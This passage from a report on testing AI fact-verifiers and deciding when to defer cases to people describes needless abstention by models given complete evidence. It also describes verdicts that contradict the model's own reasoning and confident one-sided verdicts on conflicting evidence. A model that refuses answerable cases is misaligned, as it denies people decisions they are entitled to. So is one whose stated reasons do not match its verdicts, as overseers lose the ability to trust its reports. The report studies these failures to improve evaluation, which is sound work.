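| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |

The instructions made a large difference, so an institution that buys a verifier should test it with the exact instructions it will use. With the detailed version, the models labeled fewer clear claims as conflicting than with the neutral version, so the difference did not come from calling everything conflicting. The last column shows that conflict is not the only trigger, although 35 claims are too few to rank the models.

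The panel's stated confidence was little help in identifying unsettled claims. It averaged 0.90 on the 28 conflicting claims where the panel took a side, close to the 0.93 average on the clear claims it got right. The face-mask verdict, at 0.96, was not unusual. The panel was well calibrated on clear claims, with an average gap of about seven percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, but that calibration evidently didn't carry over to unsettled claims.

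Xu had all three models' votes for 27 of the 28 unsettled claims that the panel judged yes or no. The panel was unanimous on 14. On the other 13, one model voted "conflicting" but was outvoted, so the majority verdict didn't show the disagreement. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a yes or no cut the rate of these verdicts on unsettled claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%.

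### Conflicts that the models could identify

A model might return a one-sided verdict because it misreads the evidence, or it may detect the conflict and return that verdict anyway. To distinguish these cases, Xu gave each model the claim and the evidence again in a fresh conversation, without its earlier verdict or the list of labels. Xu then asked it to state whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

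GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 identified both sides in about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had earlier taken a side (29 of 44 and 28 of 45, respectively). They reported two sides for only 7.5% and 11.6% of the clear claims they had judged correctly, so they were not just answering yes to everything. The question worked poorly for the other two models. They failed to report two sides for many claims they had themselves labelled as conflicting, and Xu drew no conclusion about these two models.

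Xu acknowledges that the new question directs the model to look for two sides, and that nothing shows the conflict played any part in the original verdict. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its own list in view. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on a conflicting claim, its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33.

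Making the list first reduced false certainty for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but the share of clear claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. In this sample, that meant 17 fewer cases of false certainty and 11 more clear claims wrongly called conflicting, so measuring only false certainty would overstate the improvement.

### Declining when the evidence is complete

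Pavlíček and colleagues found many cases of the opposite error when they tested their verifier, built around a fairly small model with nine billion parameters, on 293 claims. A hundred came from AVeriTeC and the rest from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two collections of claims written for checking against Wikipedia. The team first had the verifier search small stores made up of the annotators' own evidence, so the search was very unlikely to fail.

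The verifier returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of these. It returned "not enough information" itself for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it returned a different output, which the validation rules replaced with "not enough information".

Ten of those 18 replaced verdicts had been right. A single rule replaced seven of them. It looks for reporting words such as "said" or "declared" and has the model check whether the passages establish who said what, and when. The rule makes sense for quotations, but the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" also triggered it, because the software misidentified "states" as a verb.

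Five more of the 18 came from replies that contradicted themselves. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected the mismatch but could only make the system abstain. Basing the verdict on the model's own ratings of the passages would have given the right label in all five cases.

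On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Across all 293 claims, they also turned five wrong verdicts into correct abstentions, and the rule for conflicting passages removed no correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after the rules act. They found the faulty rule this way, whereas the final output alone would have made the model look excessively cautious. They do not recommend dropping validation, because readers have little use for a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage.

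The 15 abstentions by the model itself are harder to call errors. In one, the evidence described a film as science fiction, which the annotators took to refute the claim that it was a horror film. The model's abstention is defensible because a film can be both. In four others, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's stated reason for abstaining was that this did not show whether the event had happened. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. If so, the remedy is to state in the verifier's instructions which inferences the institution accepts.

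The verifier correctly abstained much less often when the team replaced the small Wikipedia stores with the whole encyclopedia. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it abstained on 49 with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and nearly all the new errors were yes-or-no verdicts. The full encyclopedia filled many of the gaps in the small stores, and the model usually found something on the subject and gave a verdict. Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were justified, and the team had already used all 293 claims while developing the system. Even so, a verifier that abstains appropriately with a small collection may not do so with a large one.

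### Larger models and extra roles

A buyer unhappy with a verifier's results might pay for a larger model or a more elaborate procedure. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* For each claim, they gave every model the same file, which mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims.

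The nine-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model scored lower because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims against 93. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often than the smaller model, 81% of the time against 75%. One claim named two men who were jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the attack and the jail sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the larger one answered "not enough information" because the names were missing.

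Which model is better depends on how harmful mistakes are. The smaller one made 153 correct decisions and 50 wrong ones, and the larger one made 118 and 28. Choosing the larger model means giving up 35 correct decisions to avoid 22 wrong ones. If an abstention counts as zero, the larger model is better when a wrong decision does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Wrong decisions by a court or benefit agency could easily be that harmful.

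These results do not show that larger models are generally more cautious. The team developed its instructions on the smaller model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off their extended reasoning. It also did not test the leading commercial models.

Running the small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score from 186 to 196. In a more elaborate procedure, called a Tribunal, two models propose findings with quotations, a program checks that the quotations exist, and an auditing model decides what each quotation shows without being given the proposers' interpretations. On its own, the Tribunal scored between 153 and 164, depending on which models filled the roles, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the small model's verdict otherwise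 scored 195, at roughly the cost of the five repeated runs. A person can inspect the Tribunal's quotations, but nobody has yet checked how often they justify the verdict.

The team then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. A verifier that relies only on the passages it is given should nearly always abstain here. The smaller model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, the larger one 21, and a Tribunal made up of the smaller model 38. The Tribunal judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be refuted, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365. Most of the verdicts in this test matched the official label, perhaps because the models had learned the answer in training or because a stray passage happened to be relevant. Those matches do little to help an adjudicator who must rule on the evidence in the file, because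 the losing side cannot examine what a model learned in training.

### How often current models guess

Leading models differ greatly in their tendency to answer without knowing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, released a revised version in October 2026 that dropped questions most models could already answer. The revised version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

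Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of all questions. Since it fails to answer 32% correctly, its guessing rate is roughly 70%.

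The rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the older set of questions.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to recommend a model. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. The firm now counts accuracy and avoiding guesses as separate parts of its overall index. These questions also test what a model remembers, whereas a verifier has a file to read. The rates are therefore a reason to test a model for false certainty, but they can't replace that test.

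### A test protocol

An institution can run a useful test with its own past cases.

1. **Build the test set.** Two people label each case independently, using the institution's standard of proof. Cases on which they disagree go into a separate group, because they are too informative to throw away. Each inconclusive label needs a good number of cases. When Xu's panel took a side on 6 of 35 claims with not enough evidence, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 33%.
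2. **Vary the evidence.** The verifier gets each settled case with the complete evidence, then with the decisive evidence removed, and finally with only the search system it will use in practice. The first run exposes needless abstention, the second exposes false certainty, and the third adds the failures of the search.
3. **Save the intermediate results.** These include the passages the model received and its verdict before and after validation.
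4. **Repeat the run.** Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model identical requests for 293 claims a second time and got a different verdict on 20. Xu found that one openly available model, run by two hosting services, gave different verdicts on 22% of claims. A change of supplier is therefore a reason to test again.
5. **Report separate rates.** The false-certainty rate is the share of unsettled cases that the verifier answers yes or no. The needless-abstention rate is the share of settled cases, with complete evidence in the file, that it declines to answer. Answers on the wrong side of a settled case need a third figure.

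The institution can then assign its own weights to the harm each type of error does. Suppose that verifier A shows false certainty on 20% of unsettled cases and abstains needlessly on 5% of settled ones, that verifier B has the reverse rates, and that neither makes other errors. On a test set with 100 cases of each kind, both are right 175 times out of 200. If false certainty is four times as harmful as a needless abstention, A's errors add up to 85 units of harm and B's to 40, so B looks better. But if only 100 of every 1,000 real cases are unsettled, A's errors add up to 125 units and B's to 200, because B abstains on so many cases it could have settled.

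## Deciding which cases a machine should pass to a person

An institution that has tested its verifier knows roughly how often it is wrong and on which kinds of case. To decide which cases to pass to people, the institution also needs to know how often people are wrong on those same cases and what their time costs. The oldest rule for deferral does not account for people's mistakes.

### From Chow's rule to a reviewer who can be wrong

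Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty, c, for declining to answer, on a scale where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The machine answers only if its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the thresholds for a yes-or-no question. If c is 0.2, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. The same thresholds apply to the auditor who loses 10 by making a mistake and 2 by declining. The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes.

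A fixed penalty for declining to decide suits an auditor's disclaimer, because the disclaimer ends the matter. When a case passes to somebody else, the penalty also depends on how well that person decides it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule in effect assumes the second decision is always right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped this assumption. Their rule sends a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine, and it can include a charge for the expert's time. Let m be the machine's probability of error on a case, h the human reviewer's, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Deferral is worthwhile when

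m × L > r + h × L

which rearranges to

m − h > r / L.

A review is worth its cost only if the reviewer is sufficiently more accurate than the machine. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the reviewer has to be at least five percentage points more accurate.

An institution may have several possible reviewers, such as a general caseworker and a specialist in self-employed income. According to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), if reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to follow the machine or person most likely to be right on the case.

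### A caseload of 1,000

Suppose a benefit agency has 1,000 cases to decide, which its tests divide into three groups. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Cases | Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 4% | 28 | 4 |
| Harder | 200 | 25% | 50 | 25 |
| Hardest | 100 | 45% | 45 | 45 |

If the machine decides everything, it makes 123 errors, which cost 12,300.

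Now the agency defers the 300 cases outside the easy group. The machine's 28 remaining errors cost 2,800 and the reviews cost 1,500. If reviewers err on 10% of the deferred cases, their 30 errors add 3,000, for a total of 7,300. If they err on 30%, their 90 errors add 9,000, for a total of 13,300, so the agency would have done better without reviewers.

If reviewers err 30% of the time, the agency should defer only the hardest 100 cases. Each review has an expected cost of 35, including the reviewers' mistakes, which is less than the machine's 45 on the hardest cases but more than its 25 on the harder ones. The total cost is 11,300, made up of 7,800 for the machine's 78 errors on the other 900 cases, 500 for the reviews and 3,000 for the reviewers' 30 errors. The easy cases should stay with the machine even if a perfect reviewer is available, because the machine's expected cost of 4 per case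 is below the review's price of 5.

Coverage, the share of cases the machine decides, falls as the agency defers more cases to people. In this example, the machine's error rate also falls for the cases it still decides.

| Cases deferred | Coverage | Machine's error rate on cases it keeps | Total cost if people err on 10% | Total cost if people err on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.3% | 12,300 | 12,300 |
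| Hardest 100 | 90% | 8.7% | 9,300 | 11,300 |
| All 300 outside the easy group | 70% | 4.0% | 7,300 | 13,300 |

If a vendor reports only the error rate on cases the machine decides, the last row will look best no matter who reviews the other cases.

People do not necessarily decide hard cases better than machines do. If a payslip is missing from the file, the caseworker does not have it either. Human review is often worthwhile because the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, a possibility Mozannar and Sontag's model allows for. A caseworker who can phone the employer has an advantage over the software, but one who only rereads the same scanned documents may have none.

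In the fact-checking experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues, their Tribunal gave no ruling on 132 of 300 claims. The single small model used as the fallback was right on 63 of those 132 (48%), compared with 123 of the other 168 (73%). The fallback was software, not a person, but the result shows that claims one decision-maker cannot settle can also be harder for the next.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger on its own

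The obvious way to estimate a verifier's chance of error is to use its confidence score. The estimate is better if the verifier is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. But even a perfectly calibrated score may not identify the hardest cases. A verifier that reported 87.7% confidence on every one of the agency's 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated, since it would be right on 877 of them, but its score could not be used to find the hardest 100. Xu found that verifiers can also be about as confident on unsettled claims as on clear ones. The score also does not measure how well a person would do.

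An agency could try to fix the last problem by estimating the reviewer's accuracy separately and comparing it with the machine's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fall short. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups will probably do badly on each. The model and the expert together would do much better if developers trained the model to handle the smaller group and pass the larger one to the expert. This approach, called learning to defer, trains a model around the strengths of the people it works with and requires records of their decisions on past cases.

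A machine could also pass a case to a person when two verifiers disagree. In one version of the Tribunal, Pavlíček and colleagues used an auditing model from a different model family than their single judge. The Tribunal's verdict differed from the judge's on 43 of the 168 claims that the Tribunal decided. The Tribunal was wrong on 16 of those 43 claims and on 22 of the 125 where the two agreed. Passing the disagreements to people would have sent them claims with about twice the error rate of the rest, but it would have missed more than half of the Tribunal's errors.

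Some reasons to pass a case to a person, such as a conflict between sources, don't depend on the verdict or its score. The software can check separately whether the file contains material evidence on both sides, a task that two of the four models in Xu's study did fairly well. If it finds such a conflict, the reviewer should see both passages, because the reviewer has to resolve it.

Cases should also go to a person when they differ from those the verifier was tested on, because the test results don't apply to them. The agency should send cases involving a new benefit, a redesigned form or an unfamiliar type of document to people until it has tested the verifier on such cases. Until then, a high confidence score is only weak evidence that the verifier is right.

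When errors are more costly, a reviewer needs less of an accuracy advantage over the machine to justify a review. If a review costs 5, the reviewer must be at least 5 percentage points more accurate when an error costs 100, but only half a point more accurate when an error costs 1,000. However high the stakes, accuracy alone can't justify sending a case to someone who is wrong more often than the machine. There can be other reasons to send it, including a legal duty to provide human review.

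Finally, a party can ask for a person to take the case. The applicant may know something that the file doesn't show, such as that an employer reported the wrong month's pay. Requests are easy to act on, but people who don't understand a decision, or who doubt that anyone will listen, are unlikely to make one. An agency that relied on requests alone would miss many of its errors.

### A fact-checker that can answer "uncertain"

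Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system that decides when to abstain. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which can search the web and scholarly papers and run code before it rates a claim as confirmed, refuted or uncertain. In a July 2026 test on 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, the system answered 89 (93.7% coverage) and got 87 of those right (97.8% accuracy).

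Those figures are less impressive beside Yang's other test, which gave the same model a web search and made it answer every claim. It got 93 of the 95 right, or 97.9%. Both systems made two errors, but the one that could abstain also left six claims for somebody else to check. At the benefit agency's prices, those reviews would cost at least 30 and save nothing.

Yang interprets the abstentions as caution about weak evidence, since five of the six relied on web pages, news or forums rather than scholarly papers or official documents. However, the system put most of the claims it answered in the same category. The test was probably too easy to show what abstention is worth. GPT-5.4 got 92 claims right without any search, and every claim had a definite answer, so "uncertain" was never the right verdict. Yang notes that abstention can also shift the burden to human reviewers.

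### Routing mammograms by machine score

The best evidence on routing cases by a machine's score comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In a randomised trial there called MASAI, software gave the examinations of half the women a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the others to one. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, the software's marks on suspicious areas. The 306 examinations that the software could not score got the standard reading by two radiologists.

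*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the first 80,000 women in a breast-screening trial. Radiologists who used the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading. They needed 44.3% fewer readings, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The cancers were heavily concentrated at the top of the software's risk scale.

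| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |

The researchers assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among low-scoring examinations, but only a little over four hours among those scoring 8 or 9.

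Across the whole trial, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, among nearly 106,000 women. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.65 and 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the software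 passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Screening with the software also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, the same share as standard reading.

MASAI is strong evidence that a machine's score can indicate which cases are worth a second human opinion, but not that the machine should decide alone. A radiologist read every examination and made every decision to recall a woman for more tests, so the software's coverage was zero. Because the radiologists also saw the software's scores and marks, the trial can't separate the effect of these from the effect of the routing. It took place at a single centre where most of the readers were experienced. Most disputes over facts also lack anything like a later diagnosis to show who was right.

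A Spanish trial went further by testing a new procedure in which examinations were treated as normal, with no human reading, if the software scored them as low risk. The researchers ran it and the standard procedure in parallel on the same 31,301 women, according to a summary on cancer.fr. Radiologists using the new procedure read about a third of the examinations, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The detection rate rose by 15%, but the recall rate rose by nearly as much. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the new procedure found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the new procedure missed. The software had scored 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have read them under the new procedure alone.

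### Umpire's call

Cricket has a published rule for when a human decision stands despite a machine's finding. Roughly, a batter is out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits their body and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps behind them. The umpire judges this by eye, but a player who disagrees can ask for a review, in which software tracks the ball and predicts where it would have gone.

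The rule appears in *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, an older version of the International Cricket Council's regulations. If the ball meets the other conditions for a dismissal, the result depends on its predicted path and the umpire's original decision.

| Software's prediction | Umpire said "out" | Umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the ball would hit the wicket | Out | Out |
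| Only the edge of the ball would hit ("umpire's call") | Out | Not out |
| The ball would miss | Not out | Not out |

The same ball can therefore be out or not out depending on the umpire's first decision, so the burden of proof is in effect on the player who asks for the review. The third umpire, who studies the replays, must report them as "inconclusive" unless they justify a change with a high degree of confidence, and must not give probabilities. Because long predictions are difficult, a "not out" decision stands if the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps, even when the software predicts a clear hit.

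The same document shows how to ration reviews that parties request. A player has 15 seconds to ask, and each team may have only two unsuccessful reviews per innings (now three in Test matches). A review that fails solely because of umpire's call does not count toward this limit. Of more than 2,100 player reviews between 2009 and 2017, 26% changed the decision. Batters succeeded 34% of the time and bowling teams about 20%, perhaps because a batter often knows whether the ball touched the bat.

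Many players dislike umpire's call. *Sachin Tendulkar Says Adjudge Batsman Out* (NDTV Sports, 2020) reports the Indian batter's argument that a batter should be out if the software shows the ball hitting the stumps. Ben Stokes made the same argument as England captain after an umpire's call went against his teammate Zak Crawley, even though the screen had shown the ball missing the stumps. According to Deccan Herald, the operators of the Hawk-Eye tracking system told England that the picture was wrong but the calculation behind the decision was right.

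Hawk-Eye's founder, Paul Hawkins, makes a more damaging criticism, quoted in Wisden. He says that the original margin came from the leeway international umpires got in their performance assessments, and that it helped to sell the system to umpires who did not want technology to embarrass them. He also says that the tracking is much more accurate than the margin suggests, and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need a margin. Hawkins has an obvious interest in Hawk-Eye's reputation. But if he is right, umpire's call fails Mozannar and Sontag's test, because the rule follows the umpire when the software is more likely to be right.

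Anil Kumble, who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, said in 2021 that the system was there to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role as decision-maker, and that the technology involved an element of prediction (*Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*). This defence of umpire's call does not depend on the umpire being more accurate. Preserving a person's authority is a legitimate aim, but it may reduce accuracy, and an institution that copies the rule should measure by how much.

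A change in 2025 is harder to defend on Kumble's grounds. When an umpire gives a batter out caught and the review shows that the ball never touched the bat, the third umpire can go on to check for leg before wicket. A marginal result on that check used to mean "not out" but now means "out", according to Outlook India's *ICC Introduces New Playing Conditions Across Formats*. The on-field umpire may never have considered leg before wicket, so there may be no human judgment on it to preserve. The ICC has chosen a different default outcome. That year it also redrew the target area to match the outline of the stumps and the bails, the small pieces of wood on top of them.

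### When the queue is full

Every trigger adds to the reviewers' workload, and tired or hurried reviewers may make more mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule to experts whose reliability changes over time. The extended rule compares the machine's accuracy with the expert's current accuracy, so a case that should go to a reviewer in a quiet week might be better left to the machine during a backlog.

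The effect can be large. Suppose the benefit agency's reviewers err on 10% of cases when they handle only the hardest 100, for a total cost of 9,300. Deferring all 300 cases to them costs less only if their error rate stays below about 17%. If the extra work raises it to 25%, the total cost rises to 11,800.

An agency with limited capacity should start with the cases where a review saves the most, which are not always those with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers err 10% of the time, each review saves 30 in the hardest group of cases and 10 in the next-hardest. An agency that can carry out 150 reviews should use 100 on the hardest group and 50 on the next-hardest, which lowers the total cost from 12,300 to 8,800. If people had no advantage over the machine on the hardest group, all 150 reviews should go to the next-hardest.

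The agency also has to decide what happens to cases beyond the limit. If they go back to the machine, it decides a larger share of cases on busy days, and applicants with similar cases get different treatment depending on when they apply. If the cases wait, the delay acts as a temporary default decision. An applicant for benefits who waits three months without money has in practice been refused for three months. Provisional payment avoids this, but the agency may have to recover some of the money later. The choice depends on the same comparison of harms as the standard of proof, and the agency should make it before the queue fills up.

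### Checking the cases that nobody sees

Reviewers who see only deferred cases never see the verifier's confident mistakes. In the Spanish study, radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, so the researchers could count the 11 cancers that the software had scored as low risk. An agency that permanently had people review every case would lose the savings from automation, but it can have them review a random sample of the cases that the machine decided. The sample has to be random because one chosen for low confidence would miss the confident mistakes.

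Small samples can be falsely reassuring. The benefit agency's machine makes 28 errors on its 700 easy cases. A random sample of 50 would contain two of them on average, but about one time in eight it would contain none. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, the agency would need to check roughly 300 cases and find no errors.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so the agency can't treat every disagreement as a machine error. If they check 100 easy cases and err on 10% of them, they will disagree with the machine about 13 times, and the machine will be right in about ten of those disagreements. Somebody therefore has to look at the disputed cases again with more time or more evidence. This second look also provides an estimate of how often the reviewers are wrong, which is necessary for the deferral rule. The agency should reserve some of the reviewers' time for the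 sample, because otherwise a full queue will leave no time for it.

Random review works badly for errors that are very rare and very harmful. Radiologists in MASAI found six cancers among about 30,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely have contained none. To find such errors, an institution has to track what happens after the decision, as the MASAI researchers did by counting interval cancers. A benefit agency could compare its automated decisions with payroll records that arrive later and send the mismatches to a caseworker.

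## Decisions reserved to people by law or principle

The deferral rule sends a case to a person only if the person is accurate enough to justify the cost of the review. Some laws reserve certain rulings for people whatever the error rates are, and many people think justice requires this. In the benefit agency's 700 easy cases, the machine made 28 errors. Caseworkers who err 10% of the time would make 70, so giving them all these cases would add 42 wrong decisions and the expense of 700 reviews. Anyone who defends reserving these cases for people needs a reason that outweighs the extra errors and expense.

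This comparison assumes that error rates are measurable, which they often aren't for disputed facts. In October 2025, the UNC School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, based the robbery case on one he had defended. The models acquitted unanimously, according to UNC Hussman's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. In the real case, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. The disagreement does not show who was right, so a choice between the judge and the models would have to rest partly on something other than accuracy.

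### Being heard by someone who can respond

One argument for human adjudicators is based on the right to a hearing. A person whom a ruling may harm should be able to give their side before the adjudicator decides. This is pointless unless the adjudicator can understand what they say and be persuaded by it. On this view, only humans can do that, so the adjudicator should be human.

Most people accept the argument's other premises, but the last is open to challenge. A language model can consider an applicant's explanation, ask a follow-up question and change its answer as a result. In the mock trial, ChatGPT leaned towards a guilty verdict until it received the other models' responses. This change could reflect responsiveness or mere suggestibility, but the same doubt arises when a human juror gives way to the other eleven.

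*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), an article in a British law journal, responds to what it calls the functionalist objection, that if software can match the output of a competent tribunal, the law has no reason to care where the output came from. The article replies that the rules on fair hearings and arbitration already treat adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment. Paar (2026) argues that judging requires evaluative skill and an understanding of society, and that software can sound like a judge without being able to take on the role. Better software could weaken Paar's argument, but even perfect software would not refute the argument from existing practice. Legislators can change that practice, however, so the argument also needs a reason why they shouldn't.

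The case for automation is that people often get no real hearing from other people. A caseworker who decides from the file never meets the applicant, and a judge with many cases may have only a few minutes for each. Software can take everyone's account at any hour and in many languages. But a hearing is useful only if what the person says can affect the result, and the Robodebt scheme treated its averages as correct.

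A person who may lose a child or a home can reasonably want someone who understands what that loss would mean to make the decision. This is a reason to hold a human hearing even if it makes the ruling no more accurate. The reason is strong in a child-protection case but very weak in a dispute over warehouse inventory.

### Someone to answer for the ruling

A body that takes away someone's money or liberty should have to explain why and face consequences if it was careless. Software has no job or reputation to lose, but the head of an agency could answer for its decisions, as agency heads already do for thousands of decisions that other people make. Accountability therefore doesn't require a person to make each ruling, as some people conclude.

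The argument does rule out an arrangement in which nobody answers for the result. Adding a reviewer is not enough to prevent that, because an organisation can easily blame a reviewer who has three minutes per case and no power to change the outcome. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

Supporters of automation argue that software is easier to audit than a judge. An auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the verdicts. This wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the first file. The auditor needs to repeat the test many times because a model's verdicts can vary by chance.

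Software's reasons are harder to trust, since a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* considers a realist objection that human adjudication has the same fault, because judges may reach a result first and find the reasons afterwards. An appeal court can still check whether the stated reasons support the ruling without knowing how the judge actually reached it, and it could check a machine's reasons in the same way. Answerability therefore requires written reasons and a named person with the power to correct the result, but it does not clearly require a person to decide every case.

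### Departing from the rules

Rule-makers cannot foresee every case, so a rule may produce a result that nobody wanted. A human adjudicator can notice this and depart from the rule, but software that applies the rule faithfully will produce the bad result every time.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested whether a language model would depart from legal rules. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy more than to precedent, and the model did the reverse. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reports that in one test the model cited precedent 99%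 of the time and the judges 61%.

Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that the model was the better judge. They argue that it decided as law students do, whereas experienced judges depart from rules that would lead to bad moral, social or policy results. They assume that the judges' departures were good. An unsympathetic defendant with a strong legal argument might reasonably prefer the model.

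The Intercept also cites American juries that acquitted people who had broken the law by helping slaves escape. Such a jury usually has no doubt about the facts and objects to the punishment. Discretion is therefore a stronger argument for letting people decide the consequences than for letting them decide the facts. Sympathy for a ship's owners, for example, is not evidence of whether the sea sank it. A benefit agency could let software establish that it had overpaid someone and leave a caseworker to decide whether to recover the money. This division is harder to make when the factual test itself requires judgment, such as whether repayment would cause "hardship".

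### How much human judges differ

When adjudicators have discretion, the result can depend heavily on which of them hears the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of asylum decisions in the United States by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Asylum cases often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant's account, so much of this disagreement is probably about facts.

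If those two judges had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83. One of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so together they would have made at least 83 errors in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 41.5%. We can calculate this without knowing which applicants were telling the truth, but we have to assume that the two judges received similar cases. The result can't be used to estimate a typical judge's error rate because the pair is extreme.

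In an older experiment, from 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges identical files and asked what sentence they would impose. In an extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Because the files were identical, differences between cases could not explain the range, though the judges were choosing a punishment and not ruling on facts.

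The best-known evidence of inconsistency is less reliable. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in a session, so the order of the cases could explain at least part of the pattern.

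Software would remove differences between judges, but its decisions could still be wrong. A program that refused every asylum claim would be consistent, and so was Robodebt, which applied the same faulty formula to everybody. When judges disagree, some of them are wrong, but an institution still has to test whether the software would be wrong less often.

### Whether people would accept the result

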